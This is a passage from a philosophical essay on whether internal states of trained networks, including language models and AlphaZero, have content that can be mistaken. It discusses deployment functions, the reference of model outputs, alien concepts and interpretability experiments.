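The first two levels are thin. A statistical encoding can be very complex, and operations on it can depend on where it lies among other encodings, but Wu distinguishes this from depending on what the encoding is about. At her third level, a state is directed at something in particular, the system's later operations are sensitive to the state's content, and the state can be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation recognises. These conditions are stricter than those for thick information. A stuck fuel gauge doesn't meet the last one, because only an observer notices that it is wrong.

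Wu argues that the main theories of mind, including teleosemantics, can't explain how a system reaches this level. Each theory relies at some step on concepts that apply only to a system already organised to represent, and its explanation of how that organisation arose uses such concepts again, which leads to a regress. Her example is Dretske's learning period. Dretske wanted learning to turn natural information into representation, but on her reading a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the relevant causal and functional architecture.

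A similar charge against teleosemantics would focus on the word "consumer". Millikan explains a signal's content by what its consumer needs, and the word may already suggest something that treats the signal as a sign.

The best teleosemantic answer describes the whole process without mentioning content. One component varies with something in the world, and a second component behaves differently depending on the first. Selection or training preserves the connection between them because of the effects they have together. The first tubes that moved blood through an animal's body did not yet have the function of pumping it, but their descendants did, so explaining that function doesn't require an endless series of earlier hearts with earlier functions. Similarly, a state in an untrained network represents nothing, and it comes to represent something as training preserves it for the information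 it carries. Dretske's learner needs connections that experience can change, but having such connections isn't the same as having representations.

Wu could reply that the later component still responds only to the numbers it receives, not to horses. That is true, but the frog's tongue also responds only to nerve impulses, not to flies. Brains may also lack sensitivity to content if it requires more than responding to a physical state in a way that selection has fitted to something in the world.

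Her last condition is harder to meet. During training, a separate program calculates the loss, and engineers normally detach it before people use the model. An ordinary model with fixed weights then has nothing that detects a wrong activation, unless one part of it has learned to check another. A teleosemanticist can deny that this matters for correctness, since a state can fail at its function without anything in the system detecting the failure. For example, a frog that swallows a pellet may never register the mistake.

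## Can designers, users or human language supply the standard?

The households that share the well know nothing about rotations, but they use the addition network to decide who draws water. That purpose may determine what the network's parts are for, whatever happened in training. Language models produce words that had correct and incorrect uses before anyone trained a model. Either the households' purpose or the established uses of words might supply a human standard for internal states that nobody programmed.

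### Functions that come from use

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, his talk on ESPP's programme, Iwan Williams argues that AI systems are artifacts, so people's intentions should help to fix what their parts represent. He calls the functions that result deployment functions and defines them at two levels:

- A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
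- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting text.

The definition for components is a reply to Clint Hurshman, who argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. A clockmaker puts in a spring because she believes it will drive the hands, and her belief helps give the spring its function. Engineers have no such beliefs about a state that training produced.

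Williams answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. Williams concludes that forming them is the minerals' function, although no Roman intended it.

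The same reasoning settles a dispute about the addition network that its weights left open. In the village where household 12 should draw water, the rotations contribute to the network's purpose by favouring 12, and the part that raises the score for 5 is a defect. In the village where household 5 has always had that turn, the same part contributes to the purpose and so has a function, whether or not any villager knows it exists.

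Someone who agrees with Hurshman could object that the minerals merely have a useful effect. The part a component plays in a larger system is called its role function, and role functions set no standard, because a component that stops playing one role simply plays another. Williams replies that deployment functions differ because the whole system is supposed to do something, so a component that no longer makes its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. His first requirement for a theory of functions in AI is that it allow malfunction, and his second is that it allow misrepresentation. The concrete doesn't illustrate misrepresentation, since minerals that fail to form plates are not false. A component can misrepresent only if its contribution is to carry information about something.

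Williams thinks functions from training also meet both requirements, but only deployment functions meet a third, which he calls explanatory relevance. Researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to predict its failures or make it serve people better, and they judge success by the task people now use it for. The model's past matters less to them. Deployment functions would also help a researcher who has a model's weights but no record of its training, since she can find out what people use the model for. Even a swamp model would acquire functions once somebody used it for a task.

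### A medical myth

Suppose that developers train a network to predict text, and that 700 of every 1,000 passages about antibiotics and colds say that antibiotics cure colds. They don't, because viruses cause colds. If the network gives the myth a probability p, its average loss on these passages is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives the myth a probability of 0.7. A more accurate network that gave the myth a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 3.23. Training therefore favours states that make the network repeat the myth about as often as people do.

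One such state fires whenever a text pairs an illness with a remedy that people widely believe in. A clinic then uses the network to answer patients' questions about 100 such pairs. The popular belief is right for 90 of them, such as antibiotics for strep throat, and in those cases the state contributes to good answers because it indicates a remedy that works. For the other 10, such as antibiotics for colds, it leads to bad advice.

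A researcher rents the same network to survey popular beliefs about medicine. The network would not serve her purpose if it left out the myths.

| What sets the standard | What the state stands for | Fires for antibiotics and strep throat | Fires for antibiotics and a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | People say this remedy works | Correct | Correct |
| The clinic's purpose | This remedy works | Correct | Error |
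| The researcher's purpose | People say this remedy works | Correct | Correct |

The state has its deployment function at the clinic because of the 90 pairs it helps with. Suppose that another state fires only for antibiotics and colds, and always pushes the network towards the myth. It never contributes to good advice, so on Williams's definition it has no function at the clinic to fail at, and it misrepresents nothing even though it only harms patients. Williams could say that such a state is like rust in a pump, which engineers remove without calling it false. But many people would want to say that, unlike rust, a state which always promotes a false belief is wrong about something.

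### Should content change with the customer?

On Williams's account, the state's content changes when the clinic's contract ends and the researcher's begins, although nothing inside the network has changed. If both were customers at the same time and sent the same question, and the provider computed the answer only once, the same activation would be an error for the clinic and correct for the researcher.

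This isn't a contradiction. A wife becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if she hasn't heard the news, because being a widow depends on someone else. Content could similarly depend on a purpose, and then we would have to say for whom a state is wrong. People already judge maps this way, since a misplaced canal is an error for a walker but not for an archivist.

A drawback is that such content can't explain what the network does. The network would give both customers the same answer, so the contract doesn't help explain why it gave that answer. The contract does help explain why the answer was a failure. Williams can accept this, since he wants content to explain performance on a task. But he also lists predicting failures among researchers' goals, and the account is less helpful there. An engineer at the clinic who wants to know which answers will go wrong next needs to learn that the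 state follows popular belief. The content "this remedy works" makes the firing for colds an error, but the engineer would predict more from what the state correlates with and how training shaped it.

People's purposes may also conflict. The developers may design a network to be truthful, the clinic may deploy it to keep patients calm, and a patient may use it to find arguments for the prescription she wants. Williams's definition covers designing, deploying and using, so all three purposes give the system functions. If we have to choose one purpose before we can call a state wrong, we need a reason that the definition doesn't provide.

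Perhaps a system's own mechanisms can supply the standard. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* says that designers may decide explicitly what counts as incorrect in an artifact, but the artifact's compensating mechanisms can also imply it. Suppose a fuel gauge has a circuit that averages out the sloshing of fuel on bends. The circuit keeps the needle tied to the amount of fuel, so somebody who found the gauge without its instructions could work out what it should show. Such mechanisms are useful evidence about a standard, and the essay adds that evolved systems can have them without a designer. But a mechanism may keep a state tied to several things at once. A mechanism that makes the medical state respond to a remedy under all its brand names would keep that state tied to "people say this works" just as well as to "this works".

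A deployment function doesn't seem to require a community. The castaway who counts days could build a counting machine, and its parts would have functions because of her purpose alone. Someone who thinks content needs a shared practice would answer that her intentions have content only because she once learned a language from other people. Williams's account doesn't settle this, because it starts from people who already have intentions.

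### Words that already have a meaning

The clinic's patients see only the sentence "Antibiotics cure colds", not the model's internal state. That sentence is false whether the clinic or the researcher is paying, because its English meaning doesn't depend on what either of them wants. A standard based on language would therefore be more stable than one based on purpose.

Marks can look like a sentence without meaning anything. In Grindrod's variation on an example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace a line that looks like an English sentence about Nero, but the ant hasn't said anything about him. A language model can seem to be in the same position, since it produces the shapes of words without any contact with the things they name.

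Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that inspecting a machine's inner workings may not be enough to tell whether it means anything. They are externalists, who hold that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Names are the standard example. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* recounts Kripke's point that a person can refer to Einstein even if the only thing they "know" about him is that he invented the atomic bomb. That description is false of Einstein, so it can't be what connects the name to him. On Kripke's view, a chain of uses connects the name to Einstein, going back from speaker to speaker to when somebody first gave him the name.

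Cappelen and Dever take externalist theories written for human speakers, remove the conditions that only humans could meet, and apply the rest to AI. In one of their examples, a bank's AI system rejects a mortgage application from a woman called Lucie. For an externalist, whether the output is about Lucie depends partly on how the system is connected to her and to its users. A complete list of the system's weights would not include those connections.

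Kripke's own theory requires speakers who learn a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. The condition is needed because if a man names his dog after Castro, his later uses of "Castro" for the dog also belong to a chain that leads back to the Cuban leader. Language models may not meet this condition, because it is doubtful that they intend anything.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's states functions that concern the world, but still argues that the model's words are meaningful. Grindrod uses two theories that put less weight on the speaker's mind. One comes from Gareth Evans, who thought that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Some of that information may be false. Producers of the practice deal with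 the thing directly and can add to or correct the information. Consumers, such as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today, only pick up what producers have passed on, but they still use the name in the fullest sense.

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored the information that goes with a name, since they can answer questions about its bearer and rephrase the answers, but they depend on people to keep the name connected to its bearer. This supports part of the sceptics' case, because models take no part in the activity that connects words to the world. A model that receives live images might take part to some extent, because Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name depends on direct dealings with its bearer.

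Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so something else has to determine whether "Castro" in a model's output names the man or the dog. Grindrod suggests borrowing Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens later in the conversation can help to determine what a word referred to.

The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which resembles her account of the frog. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speaker and hearer, which she calls the word's stabilizing function. A declarative sentence has the function of giving the hearer a true belief. It does this through a mapping between sentences and states of affairs, which determines when the sentence is true. A particular use of a word has a function even if no thought in the speaker's mind accompanies it, and it can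 fail at that function, just as a particular sperm can.

For Grindrod, a use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why somebody or something reproduced it. The ant's line fails this test because its shape is a coincidence. A language model passes because its training made it sensitive to the factors that lead people to use each word. Grindrod thinks that a bigram model, which picks each word by looking only at the word before it, captures too little of this to pass. But this distinction is hard to defend. A bigram model trained on English also writes "horse" because people found the word useful and wrote it down, so the word's function helps to explain the model's output, though less well. If passing the test is a matter of degree, then on Grindrod's account being meaningful is too.

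Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer, that is, pick out things in the world. The people who wrote "Peano" in the text a model receives did so because of a chain of uses that begins with the Italian mathematician, and that chain may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him. If it does, a model that writes that Peano taught in Bologna has written something false about him.

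This argument works best for names and for words such as "water", which externalists have studied most. What other words refer to depends more on the occasion. The reference of "that", for example, often depends on what the speaker has in mind, or on a gesture or tone of voice, and Grindrod admits that a model has little access to most of these. A patient can't work out from the history of the word "that" which of two tablets a chatbot meant.

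### Do the outputs mean nothing yet?

Kim's *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* reaches the opposite conclusion from a theory that Cappelen and Dever defend. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that the correct interpretation of people's words and thoughts is the one on which they know the most. Cappelen and Dever adapted this for AI. They hold that, because we care about what we can learn from a machine and not about what it knows, the correct interpretation of its outputs is the one that maximises the user's knowledge.

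Kim argues that users of GPT-4 gain no knowledge by treating its outputs as meaningful. The argument relies on Williamson's safety condition, under which a true belief is knowledge only if the person couldn't easily have formed a false one on a similar basis. Two studies from 2023 found GPT-4 surprisingly unreliable in some situations. Wang and colleagues found that it was likely to abandon a correct statement when challenged with an absurd argument. Arkoudas found that it could state a mathematical theory correctly and then get simple applications of it badly wrong. A user who doesn't know where such weak spots are could easily have asked a question that fell into one, so even her true beliefs don't meet this condition. Kim thinks there are probably more weak spots to discover, and concludes that GPT-4's outputs mean nothing until researchers have found them.

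The conclusion is hard to accept. A village gossip who is wrong about half of what he says gives his listeners very little knowledge, but his sentences still have their ordinary English meanings, which is how we know that half of them are false. Kim's evidence also assumes that the output has meaning. GPT-4 can abandon a correct statement only if it made one, and a meaningless string is neither correct nor incorrect. Kim could reply that "correct" here describes what the sentence would mean if a person had written it, but then English already supplies a standard for the output.

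The argument also needs a further premise. If no interpretation gives the user any knowledge, then all interpretations do equally badly, but it doesn't follow that the output has no meaning. And if one user has studied GPT-4's weak spots and another hasn't, the same output may give knowledge only to the first, so on this account it seems to mean something only to her. Kim's argument is therefore better evidence against tying meaning to users' knowledge than against the outputs having meaning.

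### From the words to the states

Even if a model's sentences have their English meanings, a state inside the model might have no content. When a station loudspeaker announces that the train to Leeds is late, the announcement is false if the train is on time, but no single movement of the loudspeaker's coil is about Leeds. Grindrod's argument allows for this result. Grindrod distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words do, and claims that a model can fail the conditions for mental states while its words remain meaningful. The conditions for words can be easier to meet because a speaker can rely on a language that other people have already set up.

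A state doesn't acquire a word's meaning just by causing the word. When the chatbot writes "antibiotics", one cause may be a state indicating that a plural noun comes next, and that state has nothing to do with medicine.

Purpose and language together can supply more of the standard than either does alone. Given what it means in English, "Antibiotics cure colds" is false, and the clinic wants true answers. If the medical state contributes to true answers by carrying information about which remedies work, it is in error when it fires for a cold. People supply the meaning of the sentence and the purpose of the chatbot, but whether the state contributes in this way is a fact about the mechanism, which researchers can investigate with probes and interventions.

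But the contribution can be described in more than one way. We can say that the state indicates a remedy that works, or that it indicates a question to which "yes" is an acceptable answer, and both are true in the 90 good cases. Williams begins his talk with this problem, asking whether activation patterns represent things such as grapefruits and governments or merely words and syntactic structures. He had asked earlier, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, what a model trained only on text could represent. A deployment function narrows the options because it determines which outcomes count as successes, but it doesn't determine whether the state represents words or things in the world. Millikan and Neander would disagree about that, as they do about the frog.

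Cojocariu would reject any route through language, holding that organisms are in contact with the world through their needs and concerns before they have any words, and that language coordinates with this contact but doesn't create it. Theories of content based on selection owe their credibility to the case of animals that had to feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that they lose it when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. The objection is serious for a theory on which words put a model's states in touch with the world. It is weaker against the combination of purpose and language, which requires only that people be in contact with the world, since they judge whether the advice was true.

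### Borrowed standards

Philosophers call a thing's content derived if the thing has it only because of the content of something else, usually people's thoughts, and original otherwise. The blue ink on a map, for example, has derived content. Many philosophers think that only minds have original content and that even words get theirs from minds. Grindrod says that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald draw a similar line for language models, reserving "basic" meaning for words produced by agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Millikan disagrees with ranking thoughts above words. She explains both by their functions, so neither has to get its content from the other.

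Content from a deployment function is derived, because it depends on what people intend. The fuel gauge's standard also comes from people, its makers, but the gauge itself can still be wrong. A state with derived content is therefore thick too, provided that the standard applies to that state and not only to the output.

A borrowed standard can't survive by itself. If a company withdraws its chatbot and nobody uses the weights again, the states lose whatever content came from the chatbot's deployment, although content from the original design might remain. A function from training would also remain, because the history of the weights can't change. A borrowed standard also can't explain how content arose in the first place, since whoever supplies the standard must already have thoughts with content. This second limit matters for a general theory of mind, but much less for an engineer whose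 users already have thoughts about antibiotics.

A model trained on human text always depends causally on shared practice. The text contains people's corrections as well as their mistakes, including arguments about whether a photograph shows a horse or a cow. People also write the feedback for later training and decide what to use the model for. Even the addition network, which was trained on no prose, learned from sums that researchers had chosen and labelled. A network trained only on readings from weather sensors would depend on people less, but people would still have chosen the sensors and written the loss function.

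However, causal dependence doesn't show that the practice supplies the standard. The castaway learned to count from other people, but that alone doesn't make them the judges of whether her notches match the days. Grindrod considers a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would probably predict new text in that language well. Suppose the language happened to match English letter for letter, so that training on it produced the same weights as training on human text. On Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, "Peano" could refer to a person only in the output of the model trained on human text, because only that text has the right history. The two models' internal states would be identical, so any difference in the content of those states would also have to come from history or use.

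The practice could also change after training. Suppose English speakers gradually come to use "horse" for donkeys and find another word for horses. An old vision model that still labels a photograph of a horse "horse" would mislead anyone who read the label as current English. But if training gave the model's internal state the function of responding to horses, that state would still be correct. Users could fix the displayed label without changing the state.

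## What if no human concept fits the state?

People chose the vision model's output label "horse", but its internal states come without labels, so anyone who finds one has to name it. Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of images or texts, record how strongly the state responds to each, and look for something that the items producing the strongest responses have in common. They then describe it in a short phrase, such as "horses" or "apologies". A large language model can have millions of features, too many to name by hand, so researchers often use another language model to write the phrases.

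### What a label leaves open

Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts the state. They give a language model the label, without the activations, and ask which of a set of new inputs will make the state fire. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the label "horse" gives the right prediction for 940, made up of the 380 horses on which the state fires and 560 other images on which it doesn't. The label "horse or cow at night" is right for 970.

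Like mutual information, the score therefore favors the odd label, because it treats the 40 firings for night cows as errors in the label rather than errors by the state. A low score is just as hard to interpret. The label may be careless, it may be right for a state that often misfires, or no English phrase may fit the state.

In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that correlated fairly well with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think the name was reasonable at first sight, but warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers like to find human concepts in networks and may stop looking once they find something close. They would rather call the neuron's concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

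This is good advice, but it doesn't settle what counts as an error. If the neuron responds to a sarcastic review as though it were praise, it may be wrong about sentiment or right about sentiment_M. If "sentiment_M" just means whatever makes the neuron fire, the neuron can't be wrong at all. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines categorize the world differently. Someone who doubts this could describe many of the same differences as mistakes about our concepts.

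### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call content "alien" if humans don't have it. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system sifts through medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and points to a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. These may share a disease or parasite that nobody has named yet, or they may share a causal factor that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", in which case people would struggle even to know what sort of thing to look for.

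A possible real example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that behind the move was a general concept that people don't yet understand.

Some philosophers would object that we can always translate. They would say that an interpreter, using a method that goes back to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, can look for the reading of a speaker's words that makes best sense of what the speaker does, and that there will always be a best reading. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter of alien speech may find that none of our categories sorts things as the aliens do. The method also relies on things like beliefs, desires or rational actions, which an AI system may lack.

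If translation fails, they see two other options. One, which they call bridging, is to find something we can say whose content is close enough to the state's. A verbal description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows but captures part of it. Similarly, "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" only expresses, so it is a useful substitute even though the two don't mean the same thing. The label "horse" could be a bridge to a state whose content is slightly different.

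The other way is integration, in which we make the alien content part of our language. We might introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever the AI system detects when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever point out that this could mean two things:

- "Gloobish" might be short for "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can stipulate this, but it teaches us nothing about the feature.
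- "Gloobish" might stand for the feature itself. The system then helps to determine what the word means, but the word's meaning doesn't mention the system.

Cappelen and Dever want the second, which they admit is harder to achieve. When people defer to an expert about a word, they assume that the expert knows more than they do, and it isn't clear that an AI system knows anything. Another difficulty matters more for learned states. "Gloobish" can take its meaning from the feature the system picks out only if the system does pick one out. If nothing settles whether a state is about horses or about horses and night cows, the meaning of a word that depends on that state will be just as unsettled.

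### Alien metasemantics

Metasemantics is the account of what gives a sign or state its content. Cappelen and Dever think metasemantics could be alien too, because even among humans it depends on how people happen to behave. English names refer through a chain of earlier uses partly because English speakers treat them that way, and other creatures might treat names differently. The content of a language model's outputs might even depend on how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training text, selects and stores web pages.

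Cappelen and Dever recognise that if alien processes can fix content, content becomes too easy to find. In their example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and follows no conventions, Alex answers that rocks have their own metasemantics, based on where their quartz crystals lie. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever ask what content is for. They compare it to a recession, which is a decline in economic activity. Creatures without money or jobs could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but a sudden need for haircuts wouldn't count as one. In the same way, an alien process fixes content only if its results serve the purposes that contents serve, such as letting us assess how well a system acts.

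Their main example is an AI system that guides the world economy and whose contents are probabilities over strategies in certain games. These count as contents because they make sense of the system as something to assess by how well it guides the economy. But people designed it for that purpose, so this standard looks much like a deployment function. The example shows that the contents could be strange, but not that a standard could arise independently of familiar sources.

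Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, separates three things that Cappelen and Dever call alien:

| What is unfamiliar | Example |
|---|---|
| A predicate that we would find gerrymandered | "Grue", which Nelson Goodman defined as green if observed before a certain time and blue otherwise |
| The kinds of words that make up a sentence | Sentences with no names or predicates |
| The kind of content that a whole sentence has | Descriptions that have no truth conditions |

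Eklund reserves "alien" for the last two, where the language's structure differs from ours. By this test, "horse or cow at night" is odd but not alien. The same may be true of most states that are hard to label. We may have no short word for what they respond to, but we could describe it at length if we knew what it was.

Eklund also thinks it is easy to invent something that looks alien but hard to show that it represents anything. We can pair almost any set of structured objects with possible situations, so we need a further reason to treat the objects as representations of those situations. A language can also look strange but express something familiar. For example, if putting two names side by side means that they name the same thing, "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates is Plato. Eklund still believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail.

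The two sides also disagree about how to explain a metasemantics. Cappelen and Dever ask why certain facts, and not others, fix what a system's signs mean, and they accept that such questions may go on forever. Eklund suspects a mistake here, because there should be one general theory of what determines meaning for any possible language, with the theories for English and for an AI system as special cases. Eklund's picture is better for learned states because under it nobody can rescue an implausible claim about a state's content by saying that a machine, or Alex's rock, has its own metasemantics.

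Cappelen and Dever's approach allows that a state we have no label for could still have a content, even if we can't express it. But we would still need a reason to treat the state as a representation, and Eklund asks for the same kind of reason in the case of invented languages. Failing to find a label isn't such a reason, because we would also fail to find one for a state with no content.

### Chess concepts without names

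AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that humans don't have, and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

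AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the line it selected with those along worse lines, in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each concept they searched for a direction v in the activations that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

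Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the selected line and of a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The selected line's activations must always score at least as high in the direction v as the worse line's, and keeping ‖v‖₁ small favors directions that involve few activations. If the selected line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

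Most of the directions they found were not useful, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the later version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

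The second filter shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but not that no human has the concept. Schut and colleagues say that one of their examples, a bishop move that provokes the opponent into weakening his pawns, uses an idea that already occurs in human play. They thought AlphaZero's follow-up, a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage, might be new.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

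| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for players of this strength, but the numbers are small, and the new puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or a more general lesson about how AlphaZero plays. The test on earlier versions of AlphaZero included that comparison, and they improved less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept.

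The concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues say in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), that labeling them without oversimplifying is difficult. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In a position that illustrates it, most players would capture with a rook to continue their attack on the king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

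### Did the lessons find a content or make one?

The case for discovery is that the direction existed before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, and its connection with good play didn't depend on the lessons. A move that throws away a won game is bad no matter who recommends it. The rules of chess are a shared practice, but they govern moves, and no player has ever used a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

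However, the puzzles tested moves rather than concepts, so a player who found AlphaZero's move for a different reason still got the point. One grandmaster chose the right pawn move in the first round but missed the queen move that was part of AlphaZero's plan. In the last round, the same concept required another pawn advance, which the player rejected. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept, although the first answer had counted as correct. They also found that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

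Four puzzles also fit many patterns, just as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus. Suppose two groups of players study different puzzles for the same direction, give it the same name, and later disagree about whether a new position is an example. If the direction already has a content, at most one group is right. If the players' practice creates the content, each group is right by its own standard, and the groups are using one name for two concepts.

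Measuring the direction's activation in the new position would show how it responds, but not whether it responds correctly. A teleosemanticist would look at why training preserved the response. On that view, if the response helped AlphaZero win because it tracked some feature of the position, then it was about that feature before the study began, and the lessons brought the players closer to recognising it. Someone who thinks content needs a shared practice would say that the first thing with content was whatever the players learned to recognise. But the study hardly created a shared practice, because different players mostly studied different concepts and were tested against AlphaZero's choice of move, not one another's judgment.

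The study therefore gives some evidence that AlphaZero's network contains information that people can learn to use. It doesn't show that the information was thick before they learned it.

### Words made for a model

Hewitt and colleagues propose to give such concepts names that both people and models can use. They accept that a long description might do instead, but think it would be as awkward as describing a house every time you wanted to mention one. A word can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

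They tried this on Gemma, an open language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary, represented by a list of numbers. They used the word in prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer, and adjusted only those numbers until the model favored the better answers. The model's existing weights didn't change, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of the words communicated human concepts to the model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma in ordinary English for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, it never succeeded in their tests. With a new word in place of "ensure", it succeeded much more often. The other word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. The new word made its guesses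 much more varied. People clearly supply the standard here, since anyone can count the words in an answer.

The third word, "good_M", was meant to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the word was trained on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma then gave responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for an "extremely good_M" response, and 3.2 when it asked for an "extremely not good_M" one. Gemma refused one request for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, which is consistent with the low scores it tends to give refusals.

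An answer can fail to be good_M, for example if Gemma produces it on request and then scores it 2. But if being good_M just means getting a high score from Gemma, the scores can't be wrong, just as the entries of Wittgenstein's diarist can't be. The experiment also didn't show what any existing state was about, because the training created the list of numbers for the new word. The training made a sign with a use, which is closer to creating a content than the chess lessons were.

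"Sentiment_M" would work differently because the neuron existed before the word. Researchers could start to use the word and correct one another's use. If they always check their use against the neuron, the neuron can never be wrong. If they come to rely on their own sense of what the word covers, the neuron can be wrong by that standard, but the standard will have come from the researchers.

### Is content only a gloss?

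Perhaps there is no fact about content for researchers to discover. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory of a mental process specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. When scientists add that the mechanism represents edges or faces, they are giving what she calls a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. They choose the gloss to suit their purposes. A mechanism that computes the same function could do a different job in another creature, where a different gloss would suit it better.

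On this view, an unlabelled direction in AlphaZero has no content about chess yet. The mathematical description of what it does can be complete without a label, which would only give people a convenient way to talk about it. If one laboratory calls the direction "space" and another calls it "restraint", they need not disagree about any fact. Eklund mentions the similar possibility that AI systems in general only seem to have contents because it is useful for us to treat them as if they did.

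Egan's view explains well why labels shift with a researcher's interests. But it still faces the problem of error, because the mathematical description also needs a standard of correctness. The addition network that answers 5 to 68 + 57 may be computing addition badly or another function perfectly. If we choose between these descriptions for convenience, the mathematical description depends on our purposes, as the gloss does. Otherwise, Egan needs a fact that makes one function the right one, and whatever supplies that fact might also give the network's states content about the world.

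Shea's account can be used to argue that content helps explain a system's success. A list of the network's multiplications explains why AlphaZero retreats its queen, but not why the retreat wins games. To explain that, we have to mention how the activations relate to something on the board, such as the squares that the opponent can no longer defend. This relation helped AlphaZero win before anyone had looked for a label, so its success can't depend on one that researchers chose later.

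Egan can accept all of this and reply that the relation is only a reliable correlation. To answer her, a defender of content has to show that calling some activations correct and others mistaken explains something more than the correlation does. Shea proposes that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. If AlphaZero loses a game because the direction was active when the squares were well defended, on his view the direction was wrong about them, even if no player has a word for what it represents. On Egan's view, it becomes wrong only once somebody adopts a gloss on which it should have been inactive.

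## Have experiments found learned states that can be wrong?

If Shea is right that misrepresentation explains failure, researchers should be able to find an internal state that is wrong when a model fails, correct it, and see whether the failure goes away. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned this idea into a procedure, and experimenters have carried out parts of it on language models and on networks trained on board games.

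### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. She offers these as building blocks that several theories of representation share, not as a new theory.

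In her example, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb, although it is a noun here.

To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to read a word's part of speech off the activations. The probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right label, and it puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

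I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

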